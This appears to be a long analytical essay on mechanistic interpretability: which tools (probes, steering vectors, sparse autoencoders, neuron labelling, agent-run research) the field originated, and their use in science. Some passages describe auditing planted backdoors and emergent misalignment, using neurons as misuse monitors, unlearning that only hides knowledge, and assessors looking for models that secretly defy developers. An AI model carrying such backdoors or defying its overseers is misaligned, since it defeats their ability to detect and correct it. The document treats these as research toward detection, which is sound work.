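The label "mechanistic interpretability" also makes credit hard to assign because people use it in different senses. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its strictest sense is finding causal mechanisms inside a network. Other people use it for any study of a model's internals, for the work of one community, or for interpretability as a whole. Established NLP researchers had reasons to adopt the label, since students and funders were interested in it. In the looser senses, every probe is a product of mechanistic interpretability.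 Anyone who counts probes as the field's successes and then asks for money to reverse-engineer a whole model has switched from a loose sense to a much stricter one.

### Probes and concept directions

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a classifier on each layer of several image networks and compared these probes to thermometers. In one network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. They wanted to build intuition about networks and diagnose faulty ones. They acknowledge that 2011 work by Montavon and colleagues had a similar starting point.

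They also found that, in a small network for reading handwritten digits, the network's features before any training were enough to cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore does not prove that the network learned anything in training. By 2019, before the reverse-engineering programme began, NLP researchers had run into the same problem with language and had proposed better baselines.

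A linear probe also provides a direction. If its score is w · x + b, the activations that score 0 form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) uses this direction to represent a concept. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst trains a classifier to separate photographs of striped objects from random photographs. The idea that directions represent meaning is older. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. In the standard example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

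### Steering vectors

By 2016, researchers could make a face in a generated image smile by adding a "smile" direction. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did something similar with text. They worked on controlling what models write, and searched for a vector that would make GPT-2 produce a particular sentence when they added it to the activations. To change a review from positive to negative, they averaged the vectors for 100 sentences of each kind and added the difference to the vector z of a new sentence:

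z → z + λ(z̄ₙₑ𝓰 − z̄ₚₒₛ)

With λ = 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." This is the same method used to make a contrast vector, except that it searches for each sentence's vector.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector directly instead of searching for one. They subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the result while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because", and it wrote "you are so beautiful". They report that Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, which used probes to choose where to steer a model towards the truth. Turner's team borrowed the concept of the residual stream from Elhage and colleagues, but Subramani's team had already added vectors to the middle layers without using that concept.

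In *Representation Engineering*, published later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues presented reading and steering activations as an alternative to reverse engineering. They modeled this approach on a school of neuroscience that studies patterns across populations of neurons instead of connections between individual ones. They doubted that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. The NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov complained that they had ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Steering therefore had several inventors, some of whom developed it because they expected reverse engineering to fall short.

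### Sparse dictionaries

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse dictionary on photographs of nature, and its entries resembled the edge detectors in the brain's visual cortex. By 2015, NLP researchers were applying dictionaries to word vectors. One such dictionary splits "apple" into parts that include "fruit", "dessert" and "mobile&IT".

Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, trained a dictionary on the activations of BERT, an early transformer from Google, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). This was more than two years before Bricken and colleagues' work. They used a dictionary because probes can only confirm structure that researchers already suspect, and Nanda now gives much the same reason for using sparse autoencoders. One entry responded to conversions between units, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which the researchers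 had not expected. Another responded to "left" when it meant "departed". That entry alone scored 96.5% at separating the verb from other uses of the word, about the same as a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task (96.3%).

Yun's team ran an iterative search to find which dictionary entries were active in each activation. A sparse autoencoder finds them in one step, which makes very large dictionaries more practical, and the reverse-engineering programme supplied the money and the motive to build them. Two groups published sparse autoencoders for language models at nearly the same time in 2023, but both belonged to the mechanistic community, so this was not independent rediscovery. The BERT dictionary came from a different tradition and does count as independent.

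Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up work after Anthropic's first results. Without the programme, large dictionaries would probably have arrived years later, though Nanda later concluded that sparse autoencoders had not been useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

The vocabulary also had precedents. Stephen Casper pointed out in his 2023 forum post *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that in 2016 Arora and colleagues had described word vectors as "superpositions" of several meanings. Other researchers had studied a closely related problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement". One reader replied that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of Casper's examples, and that understanding small mechanisms can pay off in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but "a little hand-wavy", and doubted that the benefits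 would go to safety in particular.

### Attribution graphs, transcoders and crosscoders

Of these tools, attribution graphs are the one the programme has the strongest claim to have originated, although they have a precursor in relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. Relevance propagation starts from an image network's output and divides the credit for it among the features in the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels while keeping the total constant. The result is a heat map of the image, which a person has to interpret. An attribution graph instead assigns credit to features that people can label, which requires transcoders.

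In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda presented transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a huge number of sparse features, as a way to find circuits. Engineers had long trained one network to imitate another, but it is hard to think of a reason to imitate each MLP this way other than wanting to trace the computation.

Crosscoders are more distantly related to a method that Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017 for comparing two separately trained networks, whose neurons do not match up. If x and y are the two networks' activations on the same input, the method looks for directions u and v that make u · x and v · y as strongly correlated as possible. This measures how similar two layers are but does not list the concepts that differ. A crosscoder can list them because it builds on sparse autoencoders, so it probably depended on the programme too. Without the programme, developers could still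 have compared two models by subtracting activations or reading their answers, so they would have lost much less than the full value of model diffing.

### The second text autoencoder

The natural language autoencoder is the most recent case of independent rediscovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of a version by Sviatoslav Chalnev, an outside researcher, while preparing their own paper.

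In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev borrows the principle that a text translated into another language and back should roughly match the original, treating activations as one language and English as the other. The method otherwise closely resembles Anthropic's. An activation rebuilt from its English description was matched to the right original among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev cautions that this mostly shows that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. Linear probes beat the descriptions on all six classification tasks.

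The two projects were not fully independent, since both built on activation oracles. Chalnev had also been a fellow at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and had worked on sparse autoencoders with Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind for *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. The case is strong evidence that the tool could be built without Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it could be built without the wider interpretability community.

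The table gives a judgement on each tool. "Anyway" means that something similar would probably exist by late 2026 even if nobody had pursued ambitious reverse engineering.

| Tool | Early ancestor | What the programme added | Best argument that it would have come anyway | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Classifiers on each layer, 2011–2016 | Experience with large models' activations | NLP researchers already used and criticised them | Anyway; high |
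| Steering vectors | Word arithmetic, 2013; "smile" directions, 2016 | The concept of the residual stream | Several groups developed them, including sceptics of circuits | Anyway; high |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding of images, 1996 | Scale and a faster encoder | Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT | Small ones anyway, high; very large ones later, medium |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | Relevance propagation, 2015 | Readable steps between input and answer | The ingredients were available | Probably not yet; medium |
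| Crosscoders | Correlations between networks, 2017 | A shared list of readable features | They are a short step from sparse autoencoders | Probably not yet, but other comparisons anyway; medium |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activation oracles; translation there and back | Test cases and trained researchers | Chalnev's version | Anyway; medium |

### Habits, assumptions and shared code

Reverse engineering has also encouraged researchers to test their explanations by intervening in a model. One standard test is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two teams in 2020, one led by Vig and the other by Geiger, although a popular 2022 guide by Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper about editing facts. A reader of Casper's post connects causal scrubbing to Geiger's work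 on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a complicated one.

The programme seems to have spread the habit of checking results causally more than it invented it. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic papers on attention patterns do this more often than earlier work did, but that much research under the mechanistic label now rarely mentions causality.

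The assumption that concepts are linear directions is just as useful, since probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all rely on it. It goes back at least to word vectors, and Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition strengthened it. But it may be too simple, because Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that recurrent networks, an older design, can store sequences nonlinearly.

Shared code and trained dictionaries are easier to credit to the programme. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B, and Anthropic has published its circuit-tracing library and text autoencoders for open models. These save other researchers a lot of computing, but mainly on tools that require a lot of it.

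### Whether direct work would have trained the same people

The DeepMind team reports that mechanistic interpretability researchers' "skills, tools and tastes", in Nanda's words, transfer well to neglected problems outside reverse engineering. But researchers might have learned the same skills from direct work, and Nanda's advice to others gives this some support. He suggests switching to focused projects if several rounds of open-ended exploration produce nothing useful, partly because the skills learned on those projects will make later exploration more productive.

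It is less clear that building safety tools directly would have attracted as many people. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community drew newcomers from outside NLP and even outside machine learning, often because they feared that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Charities associated with effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants, and MATS became a main way into the field. A programme to build safety tools directly could also have appealed to those fears and applied for those grants.

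However, NLP researchers had offered a way to study language models for years without attracting this much interest, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, on how excited pre-PhD researchers were about mechanistic interpretability in particular. The prospect of understanding a mind-like machine may have attracted people who would not have joined the field to build better misuse filters.

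Some of those recruits would otherwise have done different safety work, so not all of their later output is due to the programme. Casper often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. This weakened the training by making them more likely to spend time reinventing what others had already built. Direct work would probably have taught most of the same skills, though perhaps to fewer people.

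## Readable neurons and research done by AI agents

Ambitious reverse engineering takes a lot of compute and labor, partly because researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to make a model readable, and partly because people then have to read it. The need for both may be falling. In October 2026, a researcher who helped start the field argued that models' own neurons are readable without a second network. AI agents can also now do much of the reading.

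### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped write *Zoom In*, which gave the field its two best-known signs that networks mix unrelated concepts. One was a neuron that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, and the other was a car feature that seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. Cammarata says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues misread this evidence.

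*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, and that its inputs looked unrelated because people sorted them by subject instead of shape. The original idea was that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now finds that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

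InceptionV1, the network in both examples, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in its architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with improvements that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

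That figure depends on what one person finds easy. His experiment with networks spanning a 300-fold range of sizes is more informative because it tests a prediction. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has several for different kinds.

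A redesigned network is weak evidence about the original, and Gao's sparse transformers had the same problem. But Gao's models are far less efficient than ordinary ones, whereas engineers adopted Cammarata's changes to make networks learn better and unintentionally made them readable. Other modern networks may also be readable as a side effect of changes meant to improve learning.

### The same claim about language models

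Neurons in most current language models are a little more complicated than the simple kind that outputs either zero or a positive number. Each one computes its activation from the residual stream x as

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × w to the stream, where g, u and w are fixed lists of weights. SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.9. With u · x = 2, the neuron adds about 5.7w to the stream, and with u · x = −2 it subtracts 5.7w. The same neuron can therefore have opposite effects on two kinds of text, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

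In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. He attributes most of the exceptions to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns related to its earlier ones during training. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

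In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise to 90% is less dramatic than it looks, because the models, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron all changed in between. Cammarata says the exact share depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because his tool covered only the preceding text, but he then noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. This correction is fair, but a person who expects to find one meaning can usually think of some link between two examples, so the claim needs tests that do not rely on anyone's judgment of which examples belong together.

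Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata has since acknowledged that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

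Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone may know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing which later neurons use it or how the model would behave without it. The residual stream may also still be in superposition even if the neurons are readable. An MLP has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so even neurons with a single meaning have to write to the stream in overlapping directions.

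### Testing descriptions without relying on taste

Potts's complaint has had less force since November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which provides measurements to go with the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

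They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model that saw only the description predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate a neuron's activity token by token where that activity was high. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
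- Agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is particularly good evidence, since a vague description would not help anyone write such a passage. The first result is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a judge needs only the general subject to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. An auditor might need to know whether the neuron also responds to Utah. The 73% figure leaves a gap for each neuron, and these gaps could add up across a chain of many neurons. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

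*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the sparsity figure comes from a single model, and that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. The post also reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Larger models still need more neurons in total, because they have so many more of them.

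| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a list of 286,000 labels would be a poor explanation of one token, because someone would still have to work out which neurons matter and how they combine. The group also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. It has not run that check on the model Goodfire used, and it has not yet tested the 90% claim.

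testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The post also recalls that Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain and anticipate problems that appear in unexpected situations. Descriptions that researchers test on ordinary text are least reliable for exactly those situations.

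### Detectors and steering vectors that need no training

Two researchers at Anthropic tested whether readable neurons are useful for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they first looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work had looked at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

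They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons rather than just one, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

In the second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the words their outputs made more likely. Without any labelled examples or further training, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

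A developer who has the labels should therefore still train a probe. The neurons could be used to detect a new kind of misuse that nobody has collected examples of, which is where Marks expects interpretability to help. They could also serve as a temporary monitor while the developer collects examples.

The neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors, and using them saves effort. But prompting did better overall than most trained steering methods in *AxBench* and later comparisons, so matching those methods does not make neurons the best choice for ordinary requests.

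Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. The fine-tuned models had planted backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits learned from data that never mentioned those traits. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and fine-tuning had mostly repurposed existing neurons. This is another form of model diffing and has the same main weakness, since the auditor needs the earlier version and the test cases are planted.

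Another experiment examined "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how. This is a valuable warning for developers who count unlearning as a safeguard, because testing only the model's answers could make the knowledge appear to be gone.

These results complicate any count of the spinoffs. Researchers gave up on neurons because of superposition and spent several years and a lot of computing on sparse autoencoders. If a model's own neurons do many of the same jobs, part of that work duplicated what developers already had. But the people now returning to neurons learned how to test them during those years. Goodfire is also not the only organisation returning to neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November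 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and accurate.

### From writing labels to running experiments

Nobody could read hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so all of this work depends on automation. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 looked at passages on which a neuron was active, wrote a description of the neuron, and then predicted its activity from the description alone. Descriptions scored higher when the predictions were closer to the neuron's actual activity. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues released a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 of them. The model that wrote the descriptions had only 8 billion parameters, which kept the cost low, and on automated measures they were about as good as a human expert's.

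Those measures score a description by how well it predicts when a neuron is active, and they can miss what the neuron does. The automatically generated description of the "John" neuron does not mention John.

A model that reads passages can only summarise the examples it receives. MAIA, an agent MIT researchers introduced in 2024, can run experiments on vision models. For example, it could test whether a neuron detects bow ties by generating pictures of the same man with and without a bow tie and comparing the neuron's responses. Goodfire's agents apply the same principle to language.

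By 2026 researchers were giving agents whole studies to carry out. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten of each kind:

1. agents' attempts to replicate established papers
2. agents' work on open questions, such as which circuits detect sarcasm
3. code and papers by people

They built a second set of agents to check this work. These checkers compared the claims with the evidence, reran the code, and tested whether the findings held for new data or another model. Human experts used the same checklists and took 2.2 hours per study on average. The checkers agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time and caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found. They also reported 51 problems the experts had missed. An agent that could not run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time.

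The research itself did much worse. Over 90% of the studies failed at least one test of reproducibility, and 80% failed a test of coherence. When checkers replicated one study, they found a correlation of 0.72 between a circuit's answers and the full model's. The agent had reported 0.66 because it used only some of the examples. The circuit was, if anything, better than reported, but readers could not have known that from the report.

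The failure rates need careful reading because Bai and colleagues ran each check three times and recorded a failure if any run failed. Many of the faults were problems such as missing software packages, which also occurred in the human work. Only one expert, who was also an author, judged each study. The preprint dates from February, and agents have improved a great deal since. Still, the experiment suggests that agents were better at finding faults in this kind of research than at avoiding them. This is useful because labs can run the checkers on the researchers' work before a person reads it.

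### Networks small enough to have no excuse

AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks, gives reason to temper optimism about both readable neurons and research done by AI agents. Its 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, few enough for people to study without the help of agents, yet ARC's researchers could explain roughly what just 5 of them compute.

Cammarata could reply that these networks are unusual because they have few neurons and learn artificial tasks. Each neuron may therefore have to do more than a neuron in a large model that learns from ordinary text. That seems plausible, and it would mean that parts of a language model are easier to label than parts of a toy network. But predicting when a neuron is active, as Goodfire does with its descriptions, is easier than predicting how often the whole network is wrong, which is what ARC wants to do.

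The collection would also be a practical test of automated research. An agent needs almost no compute to run an experiment on a 432-parameter network, and ARC's standard does not depend on whether anyone thinks an explanation sounds right. If agents explained the rest of the collection, that would be much better evidence for full reverse engineering than another million neuron labels.

### Whether cheaper research favours the long programme

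Automation also makes it easier to build safety tools directly. An agent that can study a circuit can also collect training examples for a probe, try out prompts, or question a suspect model. In AuditBench, the investigating agent gained more from better prompting tools than from white-box tools.

The invented programme used earlier to compare the two approaches shows what follows. Direct work was worth 25 and finishing the long programme 500. The programme's tools were worth 40, of which 30 would have come anyway, so it needed a 3% chance of finishing. Suppose agents double the value of both kinds of practical work, to 50 for direct work and 80 for the tools. Other people can now build the same tools faster too, so the share that would have come anyway might rise from three quarters to seven eighths, which still leaves 10. The two choices are then equal when

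500p + 10 = 50

which gives p = 8%. Automation has made the spinoff argument weaker, and the long programme is the better choice only if automation also raises the chance of finishing from 3% to more than 8%.

AI agents might help long-horizon interpretability research more than they help its near-term spinoffs. Agents can read every neuron in a large model, which people could never have done, whereas people could already build a misuse filter. Agents also work best when a computer can score the result, and researchers can score a neuron description or a proposed circuit without waiting for a real incident. However, AlgZoo suggests that some of the obstacles come from a lack of ideas rather than a lack of labour. Faster research would also bring more powerful models sooner, leaving less time for a long programme to produce results.

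With automation, the case for ambitious reverse engineering therefore rests again on its original goal rather than on its early by-products. Anthropic's team has not drawn that conclusion about its own work. Ten days after the company published the neuron studies, Lindsey described the team's turn towards work that produces useful results within 18 months.

### OpenAI opens its doors to Goodfire

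At least one large developer wants what this research might provide. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the assignments. Goodfire's researchers will analyse signals inside models, monitor training, look for abnormal behaviour and help improve the models. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly defy their developers, and Transluce will test OpenAI's safety evaluations.

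Outside researchers who handle sensitive material have to work in OpenAI's offices on its equipment. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information. A committee of its board can read the full reports.

The arrangement followed talks about OpenAI's possible acquisition of Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. According to *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

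A possible price of over $5 billion is good evidence that OpenAI expected the research to be useful, but not evidence that it is. OpenAI also has a specific need, to learn what went wrong in its own systems and whether it is happening again. Pragmatic researchers would be equally glad to take on this practical safety problem. Goodfire's independence deserves some scrutiny too, since it will assess OpenAI, which recently considered buying it. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The most convincing result would be a flaw that Goodfire found in a model's internals during training, that OpenAI's other monitors had missed, and that somebody then confirmed in the model's behaviour.

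## Scientific discoveries from trained models

A model that predicts proteins, genomes or chess moves better than people do may have learned something people don't know. If interpretability researchers could extract that knowledge, their work would also be useful outside AI safety. Goodfire, which now examines OpenAI's models, also sells its methods to biologists.

Three questions help to judge any such discovery:

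- **Novelty:** did experts in the subject already know it?
- **Outside confirmation:** does it hold up in new patients, laboratory experiments or other evidence that does not come from the model?
- **Simpler routes:** would ordinary statistics on the same data have found it?

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its activations nevertheless encode many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

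AlphaZero picks its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v that could explain the preference:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · pₜ ≥ v · rₜ at every step t

Here pₜ and rₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising the sum favours directions with few nonzero entries. A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the condition needs a minimum gap. Suppose the minimum gap is 1, and the preferred activations exceed the rejected ones by (1, 1, 0) after one move and (1, −1, 2) after two. The solution with the smallest sum is then (1, 0, 0).

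To find out which directions represented concepts that could be taught, the researchers chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom picked the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts.

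Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

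In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since whole-number changes in this pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice a standard error of 0.3.

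It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may simply have prepared them to look for strange moves. The researchers compared concept-based lessons with lessons on random AlphaZero positions when they trained the earlier version of the program, but not when they taught the grandmasters. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero.

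The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, not the directions, and chess players can already study positions and moves in AlphaZero's published games. The directions were useful for choosing and grouping the puzzles. A good control would be to teach other grandmasters with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagree, without sorting the positions by concept. The researchers had already used such disagreements to narrow their search.

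The concepts may well be new, but they are hard to put into words, and the researchers warn that their descriptions may miss some of the depth. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the early layers of another strong chess model encode human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers could contain unfamiliar ideas, but a poor match with human concepts does not prove that they do.

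### Protein features and missing labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are appealing for science because they don't need labelled examples. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, acknowledges that SAEs tend to do worse than linear probes but argues that they are useful for finding new concepts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar argument for images, with an example from ecology.

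In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied the method to a small version of ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They expanded the activations of the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features and compared these with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a label, versus at most 46 neurons.

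Those totals exaggerate the difference, because there were 32 times as many features as neurons. About 25% of features matched a biological concept in the best layer, compared with 14% of neurons. The better evidence is that the features covered 143 kinds of label and the neurons only 15. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders, no features matched these concepts, although hundreds still detected individual amino acids. The original matches therefore depended on something ESM-2 had learned.

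Simon and Zou scored matches fairly generously, counting a whole region as found if a feature was active anywhere in it. One feature, for example, is active on just two amino acids in a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active outside such regions but covered only 1.1% of their amino acids, which would give it an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and coverage) of about 0.02. Counting whole regions raised its score to 1. This is reasonable for a feature that identifies a region by its most distinctive point.

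A feature that matches a known label is a rediscovery, so anything new has to come from the mismatches. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in some proteins, and was strongly active on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, already listed the pattern in that protein, so Swiss-Prot was just missing a label, which is useful for its curators to know but not new biology. Another feature pointed to possible sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind to other molecules, but Simon and Zou say these need further validation.

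Laboratory data have confirmed that some features in protein models are related to protein function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with existing experiments on mutated proteins. Mutations that silenced a feature at more positions tended to cause a greater loss of function. For one family of enzymes, the effect was concentrated in a region that biologists already knew was important, so the comparison supports the features but does not reveal new biology.

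Features may be more useful for engineering proteins. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) reports that, with as few as 24 labelled sequences, SAE features matched or beat ESM-2's ordinary activations at predicting how well a protein works. Steering with them produced top-scoring variants in 83% of cases compared with designing from ESM-2 alone. This is more encouraging than the results on language, where Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average benefit from SAE probes when examples were scarce. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* also reports that steering increased predicted enzyme activity, which is weaker evidence than a measured increase.

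### Finding viruses with Evo 2

Evo 2 is a large model of DNA from many kinds of organism. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE that the company trained on one of the model's layers with the Arc Institute, a research organisation. One feature responded to prophages, which are viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists want to find prophages partly because they may help spread antibiotic resistance.

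*LAMBDA* (LeAnn Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad, which combines searches for known genes with a neural network | 0.794 |
| PHASTER, which looks for similarity to known viruses | 0.786 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
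| Classifier based on ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller DNA model | 0.658 |
| Evo 2's prophage feature | 0.636 |

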